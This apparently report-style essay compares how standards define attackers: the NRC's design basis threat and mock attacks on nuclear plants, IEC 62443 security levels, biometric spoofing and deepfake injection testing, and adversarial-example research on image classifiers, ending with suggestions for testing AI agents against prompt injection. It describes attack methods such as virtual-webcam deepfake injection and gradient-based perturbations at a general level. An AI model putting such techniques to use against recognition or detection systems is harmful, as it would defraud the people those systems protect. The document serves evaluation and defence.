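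It also makes the published wording a poor guide to how demanding the threat is. The rule describes the saboteurs and the thieves in almost identical terms. But NRC officials told GAO that sites holding weapons-usable material face a more stringent threat than power plants, because the consequences of theft could be much greater. Most of that difference must be in the part the public can't read.

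### From intelligence to a number

The NRC's threat assessment staff review information from the intelligence agencies, since the NRC gathers no intelligence itself. At the time of GAO's review, they reported to the commissioners twice a year. In 1999 the staff began developing a screening process to decide which weapons, tactics and other "adversary characteristics" to recommend. They first set aside anything already in the design basis threat and anything more typical of a foreign army than of terrorists. For each remaining characteristic, they considered which groups had used it, how often, and whether they had used it in a stable country or in a civil war. They also considered how easy it was to obtain and whether the target had been as well guarded as a nuclear plant.

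The staff had little evidence to screen because terrorists had seldom attacked anything comparable, so they reasoned by analogy. They chose a number of attackers within the range of most known terrorist cells worldwide, and rejected a larger number because a bigger group would be more likely to be caught while preparing. They also assumed that several cells acting together, as on September 11, 2001, would not necessarily all attack the same plant. For the vehicle bomb, they looked at past bombings, including the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which was equivalent to 4,800 pounds of TNT. They chose the size of the boat bomb partly by the damage it would do. It had to be big enough to wreck a plant's water intake, and a larger bomb would have done little more damage.

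Intelligence and law enforcement officials had no information that contradicted the NRC's number of attackers, though they stressed how uncertain it was. This is weak support for the number, because a different team could have studied the same attacks and reached a different one, and the screening process would not have shown which team was right.

### What a private operator does not have to stop

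Since 1967, NRC rules have excused operators from defending against "an enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. According to NRC officials, the original worry was a Cuban attack on a plant in Florida. In 2003, when the NRC revised the threat that plants must defend against, it did not use this rule to exclude al Qaeda. It held that a private security force cannot reasonably be expected to defend against every threat, and it left air attacks chiefly to the government, though plants must take readily available measures to limit the damage from them. Guards must keep attackers from destroying or disabling vital equipment, but they need not defeat them, because that could require offensive tactics that the law forbids private companies to use.

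The design basis threat is thus both a forecast and a division of responsibility. Operators deal with attackers within its limits, and federal, state and local authorities are responsible for those beyond them. The division works only if everyone knows why the limits are set where they are. In 2003 the commissioners asked their lawyers to set out what makes an attacker an "enemy of the United States". The lawyers wrote an analysis, but the commissioners never agreed on a definition, or on criteria for what is reasonable to ask of a private force.

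### The 2003 revision and the industry's objections

The NRC issued its first design basis threat for power plants in the late 1970s. It added a vehicle bomb after the World Trade Center bombing and a driver's intrusion at a nuclear plant, both in 1993. After September 2001, it revised the threat to include more attackers, more weapons and a bigger bomb. In 2005 Congress told the NRC to set a new design basis threat through public rulemaking. According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS 2006), the main additions in the proposed rule included attacks by several teams at once, attackers prepared to die, and vehicle bombs timed to coincide with an assault. The rule became final in 2007 and still left out attacks from the air.

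The argument about industry influence concerns events between January and April 2003. The NRC's staff sent a draft to the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's lobbying group, and to other federal agencies and state governments. NEI objected to several elements, partly because of cost.

| Element | NEI's objection | Staff's final recommendation | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
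| Vehicle bomb | Improbable at that size, and some sites lack the land for barriers | Reduced to the size NEI proposed | Accepted the reduced size |
| Weapons | One would cost $1–7 million per site to defend against, plus up to $2 million a year | Removed several | Removed two more |
| Violent insider | $2–8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff | Kept | Kept, but let operators reduce the likelihood by vetting and monitoring employees |

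The staff had good evidence for the two weapons that the commissioners removed. One had turned up in weapons caches inside the United States, and the other in captured terrorist training videos. The commissioners gave no reason in the memorandum recording their decision. One commissioner wrote that the weapons were representative of an enemy of the United States. Another accepted that the threat was growing but first wanted to know whether private guards could reasonably defend against it. The Department of Energy's design basis threat for its own nuclear sites included weapons that the NRC had left out.

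GAO considered the process "generally logical and well defined", but thought it created the appearance that the NRC had fitted the threat to what the industry found feasible. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security* was harsher. Brian, who spoke for the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the industry had been allowed to lobby the security staff for lower standards.

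The NRC replied that its staff had changed the draft after further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not because the industry objected. It said it had analysed threats and consulted the industry at the same time only because it wanted to move quickly after September 2001, and had since gone back to doing them one after the other. It also argued that detailed criteria would restrict the commissioners unduly, and that their written votes already explained their reasons. GAO was not persuaded, because the intelligence had not changed when the staff revised the draft, and the votes showed that commissioners had applied different criteria.

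GAO's argument is stronger, although it doesn't prove that lobbying decided the outcome. A regulator can properly consider cost when deciding what a private company must do, as GAO accepted. The problem is presenting a judgement about cost as a judgement about the attacker. If the NRC had recorded a weapon as plausible but too expensive for operators to counter, the government would have known that it had to provide the remaining protection. According to the web page for GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants*, the NRC later improved its process by moving the first evaluation of industry comments to a different branch. The threat staff now assess a proposed change before they hear from the industry.

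The design basis threat is under discussion again. In October 2025, NEI recommended revisions to it in a non-public letter to the NRC. The two held a closed meeting about the letter the following February, according to an NRC notice. They met again in July to discuss a presidential order that directs the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks", according to the NRC's *Closed Meeting with Industry to Discuss the Design Basis Threat*.

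### Mock attacks

The NRC tests its attacker model with mock attacks during force-on-force inspections. A trained team attacks a plant with the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat, and the plant's guards try to stop it. Laser equipment shows who has been hit. The attackers aim for a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 33 exercises for 2025, of which the NRC rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective.

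Plants used to do much worse. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) describes an earlier programme in which 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 failed to stop the attackers, even though their owners had strengthened security beforehand. Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, agrees that security has improved significantly since then.

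A high pass rate shows that guards can handle the attacker in the specification, but they might not handle a different one. At one plant, GAO's staff saw guards in two scenarios leave their armoured posts outside and move indoors once they had accounted for the number of attackers in the design basis threat. This left a hole in the perimeter uncovered, and a real group with one more member could have entered through it. The operator spent $37 million on improvements and then passed a second inspection. GAO also found that the NRC had approved optional exercises with attackers who exceed the design basis threat, for plants that had clearly won their first two exercises. Such exercises would help show whether a defence weakens gradually or collapses when attackers exceed the specification.

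In April 2026 the commissioners decided to hand these exercises over to the operators. According to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), after the current three-year cycle the NRC will observe one exercise that the operator conducts. The NRC will also stop characterising exercises as wins or losses and concentrate on what each side learns. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, defended the changes in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He said that operators know their own plants best, which makes the scenarios more realistic, and that the NRC would still choose the target. Lyman objects that operators will have many chances to tilt the exercise in the guards' favour. Groom is right that a serious attacker would study the plant, but that doesn't mean the operator should run the attack, because an independent team could get the same knowledge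 by asking the operator.

NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), proposed in June, would make even more depend on the withheld numbers. Each plant now needs at least ten armed responders. The proposal would drop that minimum and let each operator work out how many it needs to meet the design basis threat. A site would also be exempt from the rest of the main physical security rule if its operator could show that the specified attackers were unable to cause a release above a set radiation dose, even without guards or action by staff. Assuming a smaller attacking force would therefore directly reduce the number of guards required, possibly to none. The NRC expects the whole package, which also covers matters such as drug testing, to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, and maintains that plants would remain adequately protected. Lyman objects to the dose limit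 because a deliberate meltdown as severe as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 would not count as sabotage under it.

### Four attackers in IEC 62443

IEC 62443 applies to bakeries, refineries and city water supplies. No regulator could choose one attacker for all of them, so the standard uses a scale of security levels. The International Society of Automation, a professional body for control engineers, developed the series with the International Electrotechnical Commission. Part 3-3, *System security requirements and security levels* (2013), defines each level by the kind of violation that a system should withstand.

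| IEC security level | Violation | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or coincidental | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

Level 1 covers accidents, such as an operator entering a setting outside the safe range. Level 2 covers people who use widely available tools and general knowledge of computers. From level 3 up, the attacker understands industrial equipment. The scale includes motivation, which the Common Criteria do not score, but it has no separate entry for access or time.

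The owner chooses the level using the procedure in part 3-2, *Security risk assessment for system design* (2020). The owner or a contractor first divides the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and identifies the connections between them. For each zone, the assessors list possible threats and weaknesses, estimate the harm and its likelihood, and compare the risk with what the owner is willing to tolerate. They then set a target level, for which part 3-2 prescribes no single method. Some companies derive it from the gap between present and tolerable risk, while others read the definitions and pick the attacker that seems to fit.

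The target can be a single number or a list of seven, one for each of the standard's basic requirements, which include user authentication, data confidentiality and system availability. A water company might set level 3 for authentication at its pumping stations but level 1 for confidentiality, because an attacker would gain little from reading the water pressure.

Part 4-2 (2019) lists the security functions that a component needs at each level, and a supplier can have a product certified to a "capability level". Certifiers in ISASecure, one of the main programmes, check that the product has the functions listed for the level claimed, review how the supplier developed it, and scan it for known vulnerabilities. The owner looks for products whose capability level matches the target level. If a product falls short, the owner can compensate, for instance by placing it behind a firewall. A third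 level, the achieved level, describes the protection of the finished installation.

### Could two assessors disagree?

Suppose four criminals who know one brand of controller spend three months and €100,000 on an attack against a chemical plant. One assessor might call those resources moderate and set a target of level 3, while another might call them extended and choose level 4. The definitions contain no sums of money, team sizes or time periods that would settle the disagreement, whereas ENISA's smart card rules at least include prices for equipment. An annex to part 3-3 gives examples, but they are outdated. It associates level 4 with an attacker who uses supercomputers or computer clusters to crack passwords, although anyone with a credit card can now rent a cluster by the hour.

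The scale also assumes that resources, skills and motivation rise together. In 2000, Vitek Boden used a laptop and radio equipment to take over sewage pumping stations in Maroochy Shire, Australia, and spilled about 800,000 litres of raw sewage. Boden, who had worked for the company that installed the controls, had few resources but highly specific skills and strong motivation. An assessor would put him at level 2 based on resources but at level 4 based on motivation.

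The lists of controls remove much of this disagreement when it comes to certifying a product. For the authentication of human users, part 3-3 requires the following:

- At level 1, the system identifies and authenticates its users.
- At level 2, it identifies each user individually, so that nobody shares an account.
- At level 3, it also requires a second factor, such as a code from a token, from anyone who connects over an untrusted network.
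- At level 4, it requires the second factor on every network.

Two certifiers can check these points and agree without discussing what "moderate resources" means. Such agreement is valuable, and the NRC's mock attacks, which involve disputed hits and volunteer referees, don't always produce it.

But the lists don't make the owner's choice of target any less uncertain, and the owner also pays for the defences. This creates, within a single company, the same temptation that GAO saw in the NRC's consultations: to assume an attacker one can afford to defend against. A customer, insurer or government can counter it by demanding a particular level, but an owner who sets the target alone can lower it without any outsider noticing.

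The lists also don't establish that a certified product would stop the attacker in the definition. A committee judged that a second authentication factor on every network is appropriate against an attacker with extended resources, and the certifier checks that the second factor is there. Part 4-1, on how suppliers develop products, requires penetration testing but doesn't require the tester to have the budget or skills of the attacker at the level claimed. Years of experience make the committee's judgement credible for well-understood controls such as authentication, but that experience is mostly lacking for AI defences such as prompt-injection filters.

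## Biometric recognition: testing a learned system against graded attacks

Laboratories that certify face and fingerprint readers attack the product and count how often the attack works, whereas certifiers under IEC 62443 mostly check that a control is present. The component under attack is usually a machine-learning model, so biometrics is one of the few fields with an established way to certify a learned system against people trying to fool it.

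CITeR (2025), a university research centre for identification technology, divides recognition into checking whether a new sample matches the stored one and checking whether it comes from a live person. A system that does only the first check can admit a burglar who holds up a photograph of the owner, however accurate its matching is. Showing the sensor a fake is called a presentation attack, and detecting the fake is called presentation attack detection, or liveness detection.

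The usual measure of accuracy, the false accept rate, doesn't cover these attacks. Testers calculate it by comparing each person in a test group with all the others, so it measures how often the system accepts impostors who show their own faces.

### One error rate for each kind of fake

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (ISO/IEC 30107-3, 2023) sets out how to test for presentation attacks and report the results. It leaves the pass mark to certification schemes. It calls an object used in an attack, such as a mask or gelatin finger, a presentation attack instrument. Instruments that are made the same way and differ only in whose features they copy belong to one "species". For example, paper masks of 15 people are one species, and silicone masks of the same people are another.

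The laboratory calculates a separate error rate for each kind of fake. For the detector alone, this is the attack presentation classification error rate, the share of fakes the detector classifies as real. For the whole system, it is the impostor attack presentation accept rate, the share of fakes the system accepts as the person they imitate.

An average over all kinds of fake could hide a serious weakness. Suppose a laboratory tries 14 kinds of fake 150 times each. Thirteen never succeed, and one kind of paper mask always does. The average success rate is 7.1%, but an attacker who finds out about the mask will get in every time.

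### How the FIDO Alliance grades attacks

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, certifies the biometric readers in phones and similar devices. It also certifies services that check a customer's identity remotely by comparing a selfie with an identity document. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sort attacks into three levels, using factors adapted from the Common Criteria's attack potential.

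| Level | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Examples for face recognition | Kinds tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day | Layman | Standard | Printed photo; photo on a phone screen; video that a cheap deepfake tool makes from one photo | 6 |
| B | Up to a week | Proficient | Standard or specialised | Paper mask; video of the person; video that a cheap deepfake tool makes from several images | 8 |
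| C | Over a week | Expert | Specialised or bespoke | Silicone mask; 3D-printed face; video from a more sophisticated deepfake tool | None |

FIDO rates an attack by its hardest requirement rather than by adding up points. An attack that needs a good video of the victim is Level B, even if it is easy in every other respect. FIDO also drops two of the Common Criteria factors, knowledge of the product and access to it, because anyone can buy a phone and practise on it. It adds one factor that smart cards don't need, the difficulty of obtaining the victim's features. A fingerprint left on the phone is easy to get, but a three-dimensional scan of a finger is harder.

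For each kind of attack, the laboratory makes one fake of each of 15 enrolled people and presents each fake ten times. That gives 150 attempts per kind, and 2,100 attempts with 210 fakes in total. A device earns BioLevel 1 if no kind of attack succeeds more than 15% of the time, which allows 22 successes in 150. BioLevel 2 has a limit of 7%, or 10 successes. Levels 1+ and 2+ have the same limits on attacks but stricter accuracy requirements.

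Remote identity checks have to meet the 7% limit for each kind of fake and a 4% limit over all attempts together, which allows 84 successful attacks in 2,100. A service can meet either limit and fail the other. If it accepts 10 of the 150 attempts with every kind of fake, it stays within 7% for each, but its 140 successful attacks exceed the overall limit. A service that accepts one mask in 84 of 150 attempts and rejects every other fake meets the overall limit but exceeds the 7% limit for that mask.

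FIDO's requirements used to be less strict. A January 2018 draft set a limit of 20% but exempted one kind of attack at each level, as long as that attack succeeded less than half the time.

The vendor sets how strict the system is, and that setting must stay fixed during testing. The same system must also keep its false reject rate for legitimate users below 5% or 7%, depending on the level. Without this requirement, a vendor could pass the attack test with a reader that rejects everyone.

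### What zero successes prove

If an attack truly succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 10 attempts the bound is 26%, so an attack that works a quarter of the time will fail all ten attempts in more than one test out of 20. For 150 attempts the bound is 2%. For larger *n* it is approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

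| Successes / attempts | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 10 | 0% | 26% |
| 0 / 15 | 0% | 18% |
| 0 / 150 | 0% | 2% |
| 10 / 150 | 6.7% | 11% |
| 22 / 150 | 14.7% | 20% |

A standard that sets a pass mark of 7% must therefore specify whether that is the observed rate or the upper bound. FIDO uses the observed rate for attacks. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 7%, it could allow only 5 successes in 150 instead of 10. If one kind of mask fools a product 10% of the time, the product has about a one-in-ten chance of staying within FIDO's limit for that mask.

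FIDO is stricter about ordinary errors than about attacks. It applies its limits on false accepts and false rejects to the upper bound of an 80% confidence interval, rather than to the observed rate. This is probably because attacks take more work to test. Once a laboratory has recorded 245 people, software can easily compare every pair, which gives 29,890 comparisons, enough to support a false accept rate below 1 in 10,000. Each attack attempt, however, needs a person to hold up a mask. FIDO argues that the observed rate is adequate for attacks because vendors know results vary and will aim well below the limit to be sure of passing. That is plausible, but it relies on the vendor's caution, which a buyer can't check.

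The 150 attempts are also not independent, since each of the 15 fakes was used for ten of them. If a badly made mask fails once, it will probably fail all ten times. In the extreme case, where all ten attempts with each fake give the same result, the test has only 15 independent trials, and zero successes support a bound of 18%. The true bound is between 2% and 18%, depending on how much results vary between presentations of the same fake. Making more fakes would tighten the bound faster than presenting the same ones more often.

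FIDO also limits the number of tries an attacker gets by requiring remote identity services to allow at most five, but laboratories normally switch this limit off for the test and report the success rate per try. An attacker with a 7% chance on each of five independent tries has a 30% chance of getting in.

### Injection attacks: going around the camera

A presentation test covers only what happens in front of the sensor. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024), a specification from the European standards committee CEN, notes that ISO/IEC has identified nine points where someone could attack a biometric system, and that the 30107 series deals with one of them. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's data before the system analyses it. For example, an attacker can feed in a deepfake of the victim through a virtual webcam, a program that the computer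 treats as a real camera.

Better presentation attack detection has encouraged injection attacks. According to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta of the testing company CLR Labs explained that good systems easily recognise a face on a screen, which motivates attackers to bypass the camera. An attacker who injects a video instead of holding it up on a phone is outside the attacker model of ISO/IEC 30107-3, so a certificate for presentation attacks does not show whether the injection will succeed.

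FIDO's 2025 requirements list injection as a threat to remote identity checks but don't require a test for it. The vendor describes its protections in writing, and the laboratory checks that the description meets the requirement. CEN approved its specification in October 2024 for an initial three years, and in the same month ISO/IEC members began voting on whether to develop an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456. ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024) includes a draft that sets out a complete test.

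The draft treats every attack as a combination of a method, such as a virtual webcam or a phone emulator, and an instrument, such as a deepfake video. At the "substantial" level, the evaluator tries at least ten kinds of instrument and two methods in about 25 person-days. At the "high" level, the evaluator tries at least 15 kinds and three methods in at least 30 days. The evaluator must include some that the security target doesn't directly list, so a vendor can't prepare for all of them.

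The evaluator rates each successful attack on seven factors, scoring the identification and exploitation phases separately, as for smart cards. The factors include access to the victim's features and whether a person supervises the check. In an invented example, a proficient attacker spends five days building a deepfake attack from public photos and free software, then half a day repeating it. Time scores 3 points in each phase and expertise scores 2. The total of 10 puts the attack in the draft's "Basic" band, which a product at either level has to withstand.

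The pass rule resembles that of the Common Criteria and is much stricter than FIDO's. A product fails if an attack rated at or below its level works once and the evaluator can repeat it once. This strictness suits injection attacks. In Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, experts at the European Association for Biometrics say that presentation attacks are generally manual and small in scale, whereas an attacker who has found a way to inject data can repeat the attack in volume. A 5% success rate is therefore much more useful to an attacker running a script than to one wearing a mask.

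But the draft doesn't fix the number of attempts, and says the evaluator doesn't need very many. If an attack works 2% of the time, ten attempts have only an 18% chance of producing at least one success, so the verdict can depend on how many attempts the laboratory makes.

The missing number also makes reports of success hard to interpret. *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* (Burt, October 2026) reported that an injection detector had blocked every attack. iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness*, a vendor's publicity, claims that its product blocked everything in 40 days of independent testing while rejecting 1.3% of genuine users. The duration is a useful measure of the testers' effort, and the rejection rate is also useful, but a buyer needs the number of independent attempts for each kind of attack to put a bound on how often attacks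 would succeed.

Even then, the bound applies only to the kinds of attack that the laboratory tried. If ten kinds were a random sample of all those that criminals might use, and all ten failed, that result would still be compatible with 26% of all kinds succeeding. In practice, evaluators choose the kinds using their experience. Their sample may be better than a random one for known attacks, but it doesn't support any definite conclusion about new ones.

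### What deepfakes changed

Deepfakes have made it cheaper to imitate a person convincingly. FIDO added deepfake videos to Levels A and B in August 2023. It still lists the animation of a single photograph with "sophisticated computer vision" under Level C, while Level A now includes cheap tools that do the same thing. The quality of the tool separates the levels, and that boundary keeps moving. FIDO expects to revise its levels as knowledge of the attacks spreads.

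The draft for ISO/IEC 25456 allows a rough estimate of the effect. An attack that needs recordings made in direct contact with the victim scores 4 points for access to the victim's features in each of the two phases, or 8 in total. If a new tool needs only a photo from a social network, the attack loses those 8 points. Each band below "High" is only 10 points wide, so the attack can fall into a lower band even though the product hasn't changed.

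Deepfakes also threaten a defence that would otherwise satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle. A system can ask the user to turn their head left and right in an order that its server picks at random. The random order serves as the key. ISO/IEC's draft suggests that having more than a hundred possible orders can defeat videos prepared in advance. But software that animates the victim's face live can follow any instruction. Against such attacks, the draft relies on detecting visual flaws. It says live fakes usually have many, but there is no reason to expect that to last.

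Figures on how often criminals use these methods are weak. Biometric Update cites a forecast of more than 4 billion injection attacks by 2028, but from a market report and buyer's guide it produced with a research firm. Governments and regulators have acted anyway. Kimery (2026) reports in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* that the US Department of Homeland Security is extending its tests of remote identity checks to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents. In Europe, Singal (2026) reports in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* that companies providing legally recognised electronic signatures and similar services face a deadline at the end of 2026 for tests of presentation attacks, injection attacks and matching. The international standard was still in development in July 2026.

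### What other AI systems can borrow

Several of these practices would work almost unchanged for a coding agent or a chatbot. A standard can require a separate success rate for each kind of attack, a fixed number of attempts and a limit on how often the system refuses legitimate requests. It can also require testers to check the attacks themselves. FIDO's laboratories have to show that each fake is good enough before they use it, for instance by fooling a different reader that has no attack detection, because a clumsy mask would make a poor product look secure. For prompt injection, testers could run each attack against the same agent with its defences off and count only the attacks that work there.

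FIDO's way of choosing attacks is a less certain model for AI standards. The laboratory has to tailor four of the eight kinds of Level B attack to the product's technology, which is a modest step towards an adaptive attacker. But it must also send the vendor its recipes and materials "well in advance of testing". This helps to make the test fair and repeatable, and the FIDO secretariat checks that different laboratories use comparable attacks. If the product uses a learned detector, though, the vendor could train it on the attacks in the test. The detector might then recognise gelatin fakes made from those recipes and miss fakes made from a different one. The injection draft's requirement to include unlisted attacks seems the better choice for AI.

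Other features of these tests depend on the task being narrow. The attacker has one goal, to pass as a particular person, and the system either accepts them or doesn't. Physical fakes take time and materials to make, so it makes sense to grade them by how much of each they require. A limit of five tries is tolerable for someone opening a bank account. A coding agent, by contrast, has to read thousands of files a day, and an attacker can plant text in many of them.

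The method also requires a list of attack kinds, and even in biometrics the length of that list depends on who classifies the attacks. FIDO counts printouts from each model of printer as a separate kind, so a laboratory could in principle fill all six places at Level A with printouts from six printer models, although the secretariat's review should prevent this. The industry is still working out its categories for selfie fraud. *Beyond ‘deepfake’* (Singal, 2026) describes a new taxonomy from the identity company Persona and the University at Buffalo that is meant to supply a common language. The problem is worse with language models, because an attacker can reword a prompt endlessly and adapt it to each defence. No laboratory can test every rewording as a separate kind, but a laboratory that groups them all as one is again measuring an average, which can hide the one wording that works.

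## Robustness tests for AI models: attackers defined by mathematical limits

Biometric laboratories have to decide which kinds of fake to try. Researchers who test image classifiers usually avoid that decision by defining the attacker mathematically, as someone who may change a picture in any way as long as the change is no larger than a fixed size. Two laboratories can apply this definition identically, and standards bodies have started to use it. But few people who attack AI systems fit it, and researchers have disagreed for years about how much that matters.

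### The standard research attacker

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues slightly altered the colours of photographs that a leading image classifier had labelled correctly. The classifier mislabelled the altered versions, although people typically saw no difference. An adversarial example is an input designed to cause a mistake. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, trace the field's focus on small changes partly to this result.

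Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the idea into a precise attacker. The attacker receives a picture *x* with the correct label *y* and looks for the change *δ* that makes the model's error as large as possible:

maximise *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) subject to ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ *ε*

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights, and *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is. The largest change to any single colour value, ‖*δ*‖∞, can be at most *ε*. The defender looks for the weights that minimise the average of this worst-case error over many pictures.

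A digital picture stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255. A common limit, *ε* = 8/255, lets the attacker change each number by at most 8, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all the numbers at once. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, has 3,072 numbers.

Mądry and colleagues searched for the worst change by starting from a random point within the limit. They computed the gradient, moved every colour value a small step in the direction that increased the error, pulled back any value that had changed by more than *ε*, and repeated these steps. They used this attack to train a CIFAR-10 model and to test it. The table shows how often the trained model was right against attackers who all had the same *ε* of 8/255.

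| Attacker | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Prepares the pictures on a version of the model without the special training | 86.0% |
| Prepares the pictures on a separately trained copy of the defended model | 64.2% |
| White-box, one step | 56.1% |
| White-box, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The figures are from 2017, and the differences between them matter more than their absolute values. If a standard specified only *ε*, a laboratory could report anything from 46% to 86% for this model, depending on what the attacker knew and how long they searched.

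The changes an attacker may make also depend on how change is measured. The L∞ measure in the formula is the largest change to any single value. L2 is the straight-line distance between two pictures, and L0 is the number of values changed. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 of them by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, and turning a single black pixel white gives about 1.73. An L2 limit of 1.74 therefore allows either change, whereas an L∞ limit of 8/255 rules out the white pixel.

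A badly chosen limit can make a result meaningless. Mądry and colleagues point to earlier work that reported 70% accuracy at an *ε* of 0.7 on this scale. An attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so no classifier could have scored 70% against a competent attacker. The earlier work used a weak, one-step attack.

Even a well-run test gives an average over randomly chosen pictures, as Gilmer and colleagues note, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular picture. The average overstates the model's robustness if attackers can choose their own starting picture. If a model has 45.8% accuracy under attack, an attacker who tried ten random pictures would fail with all ten only about 0.04% of the time.

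### Stickers, spam and knocked-over signs

Gilmer and colleagues at Google Brain and Princeton asked which real attackers have to keep their changes small. They counted well over fifty recent papers on defences that used roughly the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only within a set mathematical distance. The researchers sorted attackers by what they could submit without being stopped, and looked for a realistic case of each type.

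| What the attacker may submit | Case |
|---|---|
| A given picture with a change nobody can notice | None found |
| A given picture with any change that preserves its content | Someone streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and crops the video to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | Someone banned from a building wears a disguise that has to get past both cameras and guards |
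| Anything that carries a certain content | A spammer needs the advertisement to be readable, and a malware author needs the program to run |
| Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The first row most closely matches the standard research attacker. Gilmer and colleagues admit that their cases are only sketches, and a realistic case could have turned up since 2018. But the other rows include attacks that were already common, and the attackers in those rows had no reason to limit themselves to changes of 8 steps per colour value. Spammers often compose the whole image themselves, so there is no original from which to measure a distance.

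Researchers most often used the example of a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car misreads it. An attacker who wants a crash can put large stickers on the sign, cover it with a bag or knock it over without any knowledge of machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues add that a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them down. A car maker might make its cars less safe if it accepted less accurate recognition of ordinary signs in exchange for resistance to invisible changes.

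Mathematical distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but it changes so many pixel values that the result exceeds most distance limits.

Seven months later, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) partly answered this criticism in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences. Its co-authors included Mądry and Ian Goodfellow, who had helped write the Gilmer paper. Carlini and colleagues accept that the distance-limited attacker is "highly limited" and doesn't match real threats well, but they defend it because it makes claims testable. The claim that a defence is "robust", without further detail, is either impossible or trivially easy to refute, so they want every paper to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. An attack then refutes the claim only if it stays within those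 terms. If a defence is claimed to withstand L2 changes up to 1.5, a larger change may show that the defence is of little practical use, but it doesn't refute the claim.

They also argue that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker. The argument is persuasive when the attacker uploads a file and controls every pixel. It is weaker when the attacker can only put an object in front of a camera, or has to produce a program that still runs, because many small changes are impossible in those cases. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often assume direct control of the input without saying so.

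Studying the worst case is also useful for reasons unrelated to attackers. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas a deliberate search might find it. A car maker could reasonably run such a search as a safety test, but presenting the result as evidence about vandals would be misleading.

### Attackers who can't see inside the model

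The standard attacker is also too strong in one respect, because computing gradients requires the model's weights. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed people who build AI systems about what outsiders can access. The survey ran from April to July 2023, and 271 people answered at least part of it. Only 4.1% gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box attacker needs to manipulate the model's answers. 34.6% gave outsiders the access needed for the same kind of attack without the model itself.

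Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that outsiders may send with the number that published black-box attacks need.

| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

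The other 19.1% didn't answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are too generous to the attacker, since most of the attacks need a number of queries in a range that few companies allow. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on every system with a higher limit or none, or about 24% of the respondents' systems. An attack that needed 100 queries would work on only about 29%. A standard that caps outsiders at 1,000 queries instead of 100,000 would therefore do little against most of these attacks, while a cap below 100 would stop nine of the 11.

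Grosse and colleagues recruited survey respondents through social media, online communities and personal contacts, and left out people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so the results are weak evidence about chatbots and agents. They asked what access companies grant, but some attackers steal access or already work at the company. Also, 48.1% of respondents had started from someone else's model and trained it further. If the original is public, an attacker can download it and prepare the attack on it, since it closely resembles the target.

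In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for real-world evidence of the standard attacker. They found no case in a public database of AI incidents. A security company then gave them about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 on which its phishing detector had been uncertain. Most differed from anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found simple tricks that scammers had used for decades.

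This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. A successful gradient attack could make the detector confident that a phishing page is harmless, so the page would not be among the uncertain ones. Apruzzese and colleagues say only that they can't yet prove that real attackers compute gradients.

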